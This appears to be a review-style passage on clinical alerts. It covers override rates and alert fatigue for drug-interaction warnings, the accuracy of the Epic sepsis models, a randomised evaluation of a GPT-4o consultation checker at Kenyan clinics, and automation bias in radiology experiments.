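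When the number of appointments is fixed, lowering the referral threshold lengthens the queue, and whether this helps depends on who is seen first. In Portugal's national eye screening programme, the median wait from screening to the hospital was 63 days, according to *Performance and Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Portugal*. Patients with the same screening grade waited from 8 to 354 days, so the more urgent cases were not reliably seen first.

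## Alert fatigue in prescribing systems

Unlike a needless referral, which sends a patient to another clinic, a needless prescribing alert takes a doctor only a few seconds to dismiss. Hospitals can therefore easily let these alerts pile up, but the greater harm comes later, if the doctor stops reading them.

### From a broad rule to a missed warning

A drug-interaction rule flags two drugs that can be dangerous together. The simplest rules ignore the dose, the latest blood tests and whether the patient has already taken both drugs for years without trouble. A rule also needs a time window, because a drug the patient stopped taking last month may no longer matter. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024), a study at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, attributes false alerts to time windows that are fixed and too broad.

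Narrowing the rules is difficult because doctors need different alerts. A surgeon, for example, may learn something from an alert that is useless to a cardiologist. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues asked hospital pharmacists and doctors from internal medicine, cardiology and surgery whether Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, could safely turn off 24 interaction alerts that doctors often overrode. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008) reported that turning them off for everyone was problematic because physicians differed in how much they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how they routinely monitored patients.

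Broad rules applied to every order can produce more alerts than orders. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the system generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, compared with 38 per 100 for outpatients. Prescribers overrode 95% of all alerts.

Doctors can't think carefully about three alerts per order, so they take shortcuts. In her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs (2009) reports that physicians at Erasmus MC admitted they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts. She also cites a British survey in which 22% of general practitioners said they had overridden interaction alerts without checking them. The Australian junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*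 said they read an alert the first time they see it. After that, they recognise it by its title, colour or layout, or expect it from the order they are typing, and close it.

This shortcut is safe only if alerts that look alike mean much the same thing. One of the Australian doctors said that allergy and interaction alerts often look the same, and that telling them apart takes a little longer. A doctor who is used to closing interaction alerts can therefore close an allergy alert by mistake. Some of those interviewed had seen patients prescribed drugs they were allergic to, but these are recollections, and nobody traced the prescriptions to particular dismissed alerts. In the better-documented UCSF overdose, the physician closed a correct warning because she thought it was another pointless one.

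### Override rates since 2000

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reports the most cited range for overrides, with clinicians dismissing between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The review covered 17 papers published before 2005, nine of which gave figures, from both hospitals and primary care.

Studies listed in van der Sijs's thesis show that doctors dismissed some types of alert more often than others. At a teaching hospital in Birmingham, they overrode 93% of low-level interaction warnings and 85% of high-level ones, but only 27% of high-level overdose warnings. At a Boston hospital, overrides of allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Fatigue could explain this rise, but so could a growing number of irrelevant alerts that doctors were right to dismiss.

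More recent reviews concentrate on drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and estimated that physicians override 90% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimated a pooled rate of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%). It included 44 studies, and the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

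Neither average is a good prediction for a particular hospital. In the 2024 analysis, I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond chance, was 100%, so the systems studied really did differ. The analysis also found high override rates in places that had already cut the number of alerts substantially.

A hospital can have few alerts and still have a high override rate. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 interaction alerts for 92,272 inpatient orders, fewer than eight per 100 orders, and doctors overrode 92% of them. This rate is close to the 95% at the Saudi hospitals, although that figure included every type of medication alert. The 2006 review also found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but it included too few studies to rule one out.

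### Overload, repetition and distrust

Researchers have three main explanations for why doctors stop responding to alerts. If the cause is cognitive overload, responses should get worse when several alerts arrive together or the patient is complicated. If it is desensitisation, responses to an alert should decline over the months after its introduction, even if the alert remains as accurate as before. If it is distrust, often called the "cry wolf" effect, doctors learn from experience how often an alert is right and weigh it accordingly. They can do this without being tired or overloaded, and should begin to trust alerts again if the alerts become more accurate.

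Discounting an unreliable alert can be rational. Whether it is depends, as with the referral threshold, on the chance that the alert matters and on what is at stake. Suppose one alert in a thousand is right and each takes ten seconds to read. A doctor would spend almost three hours reading alerts for each real problem she found. This is a poor use of her time if the problem is a mild rash, but a very good one if it is a fatal interaction. Ignoring alerts becomes irrational when she learns to ignore the trivial ones and then treats the dangerous ones the same way.

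People may also discount alerts by probability matching, a poor strategy in which they respond to a signal about as often as it turns out to be right. Suppose ten alerts in 100 matter and a doctor cannot tell at a glance which ones. If she checks ten at random, she will on average find one that matters and miss nine. Checking all 100 would find all ten, and checking none would at least save her time. Ancker and colleagues suggest that matching may explain low response rates to alerts in medical records, but they could not test this because they had no measure of how often the alerts were right.

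The researchers could test for overload and desensitisation. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York. The data contained about 1.27 million clinical reminders, such as a prompt that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers compared clinicians to see whether acceptance rates were lower among those who received more alerts per visit, saw sicker patients or got more repeated alerts.

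The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). This is a relative reduction, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year (rate ratio 0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference. Patients' other illnesses were associated with lower acceptance, but this association narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

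The evidence that repeated alerts lower acceptance is weaker for prescribing alerts than for reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left almost no room for the rate to fall. The estimated effect of repeats was similar to that for reminders (rate ratio 0.84, 0.68 to 1.03), but it could be due to chance after adjustment. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more than four times as often as physicians did. Ancker and colleagues suggest nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may rely more on the advice because they have less training in pharmacology.

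Even for reminders, a lower acceptance rate may not mean that clinicians had stopped paying attention. A doctor with time to act on only one reminder per visit would accept one-third of them if she received three, but one-quarter if she received four. That is a 25% reduction, close to the 30% in the study, and she might have read every reminder. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which also fits poorly with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result reflects a factor they did not measure, such as patients who take many drugs.

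When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first alert. Much of that 99.9% may be consistent judgement, because a clinician who has decided that a combination is safe for a patient has little reason to reconsider it at every renewal. But some of these overrides may have been for patients whose kidneys had deteriorated since the first alert, and the records don't show which overrides were which.

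A study of warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts with many drugs, comes closer to showing fatigue because expert reviewers first identified which overrides were inappropriate. According to Ancker and colleagues, the only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This favours overload as the explanation, or at least the idea that trivial alerts draw attention away from important ones.

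Evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and acceptance may have fallen because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands of other alerts a year may have become desensitised before these six were introduced. In an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

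Research on bedside alarms does not separate the effects of overload from those of distrust. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* links frequent, low-specificity alarms to weaker responses from staff. Because these alarms were both frequent and inaccurate, either overload or distrust could explain the weaker responses. Separating the two would require an experiment that varied the number and accuracy of alerts independently.

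The explanations probably all hold to some degree, but the case that irrelevant alerts cause fatigue, especially when several appear at once, is stronger than the case that repetition alone does. This affects the choice of remedy, because redesigning an alert to look new would address desensitisation but would not make the alert more relevant.

### What hospital staff describe

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten hospital sites in three Australian states, conducted between August 2024 and March 2025. Their accounts support parts of all three explanations. The doctors were bothered by repetition, irrelevance and getting several alerts at once, but seldom complained about the total number. One reported getting up to ten alerts in a single encounter, and another compared constant repeats to the "boy who cried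 wolf". Some felt fatigued only on busy ward rounds or after-hours shifts, when pagers, phone calls and messages competed with the alerts for their attention.

Several also described becoming desensitised. Alerts had made them anxious at first, but the anxiety faded as they got used to clicking through them. Some began reading alerts again after making a mistake, but gradually stopped as time passed without another. One doctor thought a new colour or font would not help for long once it had popped up 20 times in a day.

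The three explanations leave out workplace culture and hierarchy, which also came up in the interviews. New doctors saw colleagues click through alerts with obvious annoyance and learned to do the same. When a senior doctor had chosen the drug, the junior doctor entering the order tended to dismiss the warning because the decision was not theirs. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume that someone else would deal with it. More accurate alerts might eventually change that culture, but they would not give junior doctors the authority to question a senior doctor's prescription.

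Doctors who dismissed alerts quickly often did not feel fatigued. They saw this as an efficient way to handle familiar information, and a few said that an alert they always dismissed still prompted them to think. Ambiguous or laborious alerts did wear them out, because they were trying to understand them. A survey that measured only how tired doctors felt could therefore miss those who had stopped reading. The researchers did not compare what the doctors said in interviews with computer records of what they did. The participants were also volunteers from urban hospitals, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are.

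Other professions have similar complaints. Pharmacists in a study reported by Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) were moderately satisfied with interaction checks but rated allergy and disease checks poorly. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies, found that general practitioners valued reminders as a safeguard in a complicated job, but said there were too many and that consultations were too short to deal with many of them.

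### Why an override rate does not measure fatigue

Override rates include both correct and careless dismissals of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Where experts checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

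The difference this makes is clear in one of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, of American outpatients from 2009 to 2011. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate, assuming the overrides the experts checked were typical.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
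| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but on these figures they made over ten times as many inappropriate overrides with the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two as equally urgent. It would also give allergy alerts priority over interaction alerts, even though interaction alerts had far more inappropriate overrides.

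Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, use the same study to question whether fatigue was the cause. They argue that if doctors had been dismissing alerts out of fatigue, override rates should have been similar for every type of alert. Perhaps the doctors underestimated the danger of interactions, or the alerts explained it badly. If so, stating the severity more clearly might help more than making the alerts more specific, which could also remove warnings that patients need. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the Australian doctors said their fatigue developed for particular types of alert, which would also produce uneven override rates.

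Judging whether an override was appropriate is difficult. Reviewers within a study usually agree closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement) because they apply the same criteria, but another team may apply different ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The alerts came from the 62 providers who overrode the most, yet the researchers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Nanji and colleagues, studying outpatients in the same years, judged only 12% appropriate. The practices in the first study had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, which should have made appropriate overrides rarer, so different criteria probably explain much of the gap. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to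 over 90% across studies.

The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are also not enough to establish whether the overrides were appropriate. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and a reviewer may accept it as justification for prescribing a risky combination, but it is a sound reason only if someone then monitors the patient. At the Saudi hospitals, prescribers gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

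### A proposed measure

Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews published up to 2024 to find how researchers decide whether alert fatigue is present. Twelve reported the number of alerts, ten reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one review, from 2017, gave an explicit criterion for detecting alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. That criterion measures a suspected cause of fatigue rather than fatigue itself. Doctors on a ward with many useful alerts would count as fatigued, while doctors who ignored the few alerts they got would not.

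Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences such as a busy winter. Accepting a correct alert and overriding a pointless one would both count as appropriate, so a doctor who sensibly dismissed most of her alerts would no longer look fatigued. Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical, and it remains untested. They suggest checking whether such declines coincide with overload, desensitisation or distrust.

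A single rate of appropriate responses across all alerts could hide the alert fatigue it is meant to detect. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts deserve action. At first, doctors act on 18 of those 20 and correctly dismiss 76 of the other 80, so 94% of their responses are appropriate. A year later, they act on only 8 of the 20 and dismiss 78 of the 80. The overall rate has fallen only to 86%, but the share of important alerts they act on has fallen from 90% to 40%. Doctors who dismissed every alert unread would still score 80%. A hospital would need to track responses to important alerts separately, and someone would have to review charts to identify those alerts.

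Another obstacle is that the baseline has to come from a time before fatigue set in, and many hospitals have had alerts for decades. A doctor who learns from colleagues in her first week to click past alerts would never show a decline, and neither would one whom the alerts overwhelmed from the start. Few studies follow the same system for long enough to apply the measure. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) found 67 papers on how hospital staff take up CDS, and only five reported results from more than one period after its introduction.

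## Alerts generated by AI: sepsis prediction and language-model checkers

A model trained on past patients' records uses many more facts than a simple drug-interaction rule, so in principle it could flag fewer people for each real problem it finds. But hospitals can also use such models to look for problems that no rule covered, which adds new alerts to the existing ones. The best-studied example is sepsis, which kills many hospital patients and can be treated more successfully if doctors recognise it early. Clinics have recently begun using language models to check a clinician's notes while the patient is still there.

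### From a risk score to an alert

A sepsis model recalculates a patient's risk score as new vital signs and blood tests arrive, and produces an alert when the score crosses the hospital's threshold. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department that took alert fatigue into account when choosing its threshold. A rule-based alert had failed there, and screening by triage nurses had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. At the chosen threshold, the new model caught 76% of cases, just short of the team's 80% target, but raised fewer false alarms than the team had been prepared to accept.

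Judging whether an alert was right also requires a prediction window, the period within which sepsis must follow. If a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the alert counts as correct if the window is the whole hospital stay, but false if it is four hours. The long window suits decisions such as putting a patient on a watch list, while the short one is closer to what a nurse needs when deciding whether to call a doctor now.

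Because the model keeps recalculating, one patient can trigger the same alert many times. With a new score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays above the threshold for 12 hours would trigger 48 alerts. A lock-out period suppresses further alerts for a set time after each one. An eight-hour lock-out would cut the 48 alerts to two, but it would not make either of them more likely to be right. If the patient got much worse two hours after a nurse had reasonably dismissed the first alert, the next one would not come for another six hours.

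A model's PPV therefore depends on whether researchers count patients or scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' medical records software. The PPV was 14.5% per hospital stay but only about 4% per score, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

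### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

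*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two Houston emergency departments, reports in its summary a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% at the standard alert threshold. With the 7% sepsis rate, these figures imply that nearly a fifth of stays triggered an alert. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would have received no alert for two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

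Epic's own tests had given better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis, which he considered too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. Epic replied, in a statement quoted by Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. It would, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would then have missed even more.

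Michigan's nurses had complained of too many alerts before the study came out, which led the university to pause them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. The model may have become less accurate when the mix of patients changed. But *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff and beds are short. More than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave died or moved to intensive care, and many of the alerts may therefore have been for patients in real danger.

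### What the second version changed

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The threshold for each system was the one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. In the table below, the share of patients flagged is calculated from that sensitivity, the sepsis rate and the PPV. The last two columns show how many scores were above the threshold for each one that was followed by sepsis within the window.

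| Health system | Sepsis rate | Patients flagged | PPV per patient | Scores per case, 4 hours | Scores per case, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 19% | 13% | 69 | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 15% | 26% | 60 | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 8% | 25% | 24 | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 5% | 20% | 43 | 21 |

MetroHealth had a higher PPV than Michigan, even though sepsis was less than half as common there, which should have lowered it. PPV was higher because specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan, a referral centre with more complicated patients. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

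The researchers also ran the old version silently on the same patients. At the same sensitivity, its PPV was 7% to 14%, compared with 13% to 26% for the new version, so the new version would flag roughly half as many patients to find the same number of cases. In August 2025, however, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 used the new one.

The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some of the earliest cases. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score during a patient's first hour, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the threshold in the table would catch about 42% of the total.

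An alert is also of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The first version included antibiotics among its inputs, so some of its high scores may have reflected suspicions that doctors had already acted on. For patients whom the second version correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture. That leaves time to act, but the study did not measure whether patients got treatment sooner or survived more often. It also counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could help cause the case to be counted as sepsis and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the second version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small, although these hospitals had already been using alerts from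 the first version.

### Sepsis models with reported benefits

Two other sepsis models have better reputations: TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), from Johns Hopkins University, and COMPOSER, from the University of California, San Diego. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that the second version of Epic's model was generally less accurate than either had been in published tests. The evidence for TREWS and COMPOSER also includes patient outcomes after hospitals installed them.

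*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) compared patients according to how staff responded to the alert. Patients got antibiotics sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, and a companion study found that they were also less likely to die. But response times were not randomized, and clinicians probably confirm alerts faster when a patient has typical signs of sepsis or when the ward is quiet enough for good care in general. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity of illness, but not for factors missing from the record. Since every patient in the comparison had an alert, it provides evidence about the value of responding promptly, but cannot show how the same patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS.

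*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared sepsis care and deaths at two emergency departments before and after they introduced the COMPOSER model. Deaths among sepsis patients fell, and more of them received the recommended treatment. But a before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed over the same period, such as new staff, a milder flu season or a campaign to improve sepsis care. The death rate can also fall because alerts lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases. Suppose ten of 100 sepsis patients die before the model is introduced. If ten still die afterwards, but doctors diagnose 25 additional mild cases and all 25 survive, the death rate falls from 10% to 8% even though the model saved no one.

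Randomisation avoids most of these problems and is feasible in this setting. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised quality-improvement project in an emergency department, where showing a sepsis warning to doctors and pharmacists led to earlier antibiotics. But antibiotic timing is easier to improve than survival, and giving antibiotics quickly to people who turn out not to have sepsis has risks.

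### A language model that checks consultations

Sepsis models look for one condition, but Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried a much broader kind of alert. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's first language-model tool, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when the officer clicked a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 42 staff on the tool in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. The clinical officers regarded it as a useful aid that left decisions to them. But they used it in only about 60% of visits, and an internal review found many cases where they had not acted on correct advice.

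*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, the version that replaced it. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI funded the study, and several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The software sends the notes to the model whenever the officer finishes a field such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red, for serious concerns, is an interruptive alert, though the officer can acknowledge it and leave her decision unchanged.

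Much of the design work went into avoiding needless alerts. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check on notes the officer was still writing, which produced a chain of pop-ups. The team had no numerical threshold to adjust, so they changed the boundary between yellow and red alerts by rewriting the model's instructions and examples. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, but the team relaxed the standard for gaps in the patient's history, which had triggered too many.

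Even after this work, AI Consult interrupted a large share of visits. At the start of the study, at least one part of the consultation was flagged red on its first check in 45% of visits, and by the end this had fallen to 35%. Some officers complained of alert fatigue. One got a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

### Fewer errors, but unclear effects on patients

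Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at 15 clinics access to AI Consult from the end of January to mid-April 2025. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of the nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and about 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

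These error rates depend heavily on who did the rating. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). The raters relied on the written record, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better documentation of the same care, although the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

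Early in the study, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved (for clinicians without access, the software ran the checks but hid the results). Officers with access either did not see the alerts, which had technical problems at first, or did not act on them. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individuals and told officers how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. During the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. The campaign may have mattered as much as the software, but ranking staff on unresolved alerts also gives them a reason to follow the model's advice when it is wrong.

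For treatment, the colours corresponded to the physicians' judgements. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and in 34% of those that ended with a green one. By their standard, an officer who took a green tick as proof that the treatment was right would have been wrong about a third of the time. For the choice of tests, the colour had no relation to the error rate.

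Patients reported similar outcomes in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of those treated without it did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Visits with AI Consult were longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. Penda's safety reports included the death of an infant with low oxygen levels, for whom the model had issued several red alerts. This happened in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. The reviewers found no report in which the advice itself had caused harm, but staff filed only 12 reports during the study.

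### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes, which followed almost immediately. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. In this cluster-randomised trial, all of an officer's patients belonged to the officer's group. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted, without knowing which group each patient was in.

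Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The crude and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the clinics contributed different shares of patients to each group. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI Consult patients and 9% of the others. If failures were more common at clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI Consult patients, the crude figures would make AI Consult look worse than it was.

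AI Consult would prevent an estimated five treatment failures per 1,000 patients after adjustment, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could miss a smaller benefit. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Some officers in the comparison group had probably also used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before enrolment began. Anything they had learned from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

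As in the earlier study, the quality of documented care improved. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen earlier may not be inevitable. Hospital admissions and deaths were too rare to compare usefully, with 14 patients affected in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other.

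The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Prescribers override drug-interaction alerts far more often, about 80% to 90% of the time, though the comparison is loose because a prescriber can rarely follow half of an interaction alert. The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers had disregarded the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses had followed some of it and would not appear in a simple count of overrides.

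### Nurses who intend to override

Nurses do much of the work of checking AI alerts in hospitals. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, include verification and alerts that call for no action among the burdens that digital systems can add. A risk score can require more verification than a drug rule because it may not be obvious which facts produced the score.

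Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, where AI tools scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes. The nurses rated how likely they were to override AI advice in eight imagined situations, for a total score between 8 and 40. The average score was 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue, so even the most fatigued group averaged below the scale's midpoint of 24. Alert fatigue remained the strongest predictor after adjustment for workload, sleep and other factors, but all the factors together explained only a third of the variation in scores.

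Part of the link may come from overlap between the questions. The fatigue questionnaire asked nurses whether they dismissed alerts without fully reading them, and the override questionnaire asked whether they would dismiss alerts, so similar answers are to be expected. In one of the imagined situations, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and dismissing that alert could be the right decision. The nurses also answered everything in one sitting, so the survey cannot show whether fatigue leads nurses to override alerts or distrust of AI makes every alert tiresome. The researchers had no records of how many alerts each nurse received or how she responded. Only one in five nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, and nurses at a hospital with established AI tools might answer quite differently.

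## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing what the AI misses

Hospitals can count how often doctors override alerts, but it is much harder to count how often they follow wrong advice, because the record then shows only that the doctor and the software agreed. If both have missed a cancer, nobody has a reason to look again until the patient comes back ill. Most of the evidence on automation bias therefore comes from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer and control what the software shows.

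### How experiments measure the bias

In a typical experiment, doctors judge a set of cases with advice from an AI system, and the researchers make some of the advice wrong without telling the doctors which. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, once without AI and three times with results from a sham AI system. The sham results were wrong for 12 X-rays, with eight false positives, which can lead to commission errors, and four false negatives, which can lead to omission errors.

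A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't prove automation bias. The most direct check is to have her read every case twice, once with the advice and once without, far enough apart that she forgets the cases, and count how many answers change from right to wrong. Doctors are also inconsistent, so some answers would change on any second reading. Suppose that with wrong advice 15 of a radiologist's answers change from right to wrong and five change from wrong to right. Inconsistency alone would change about as many answers in each direction, so the net loss of ten correct answers is a better estimate of the harm than the 15.

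Some experiments don't measure how doctors perform without advice, and only compare cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. This overstates the harm of wrong advice if right advice improves doctors' accuracy. For example, if a doctor scores 80% alone, 90% with right advice and 45% with wrong advice, the experiment finds a 45-point gap, but wrong advice lowered her score by only 35 points.

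### Less checking or too much trust

There are two main explanations for automation bias. One is that doctors check less when they have software. A flag draws their attention to one part of the image, and the absence of a flag suggests that it is safe to stop looking, so they never see the evidence that contradicts the software. The other is that they see the evidence but trust the software's judgement more than their own.

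Laboratory research on visual search supports the attention account. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* studies how cues can lead people to end a search too soon. It adds that over-reliance on software marks seems particularly strong when the marks are on the image from the start rather than added after the reader's first decision. *The message matters*, which reviews experiments on computer-aided detection, reports that people miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them than when they have no software.

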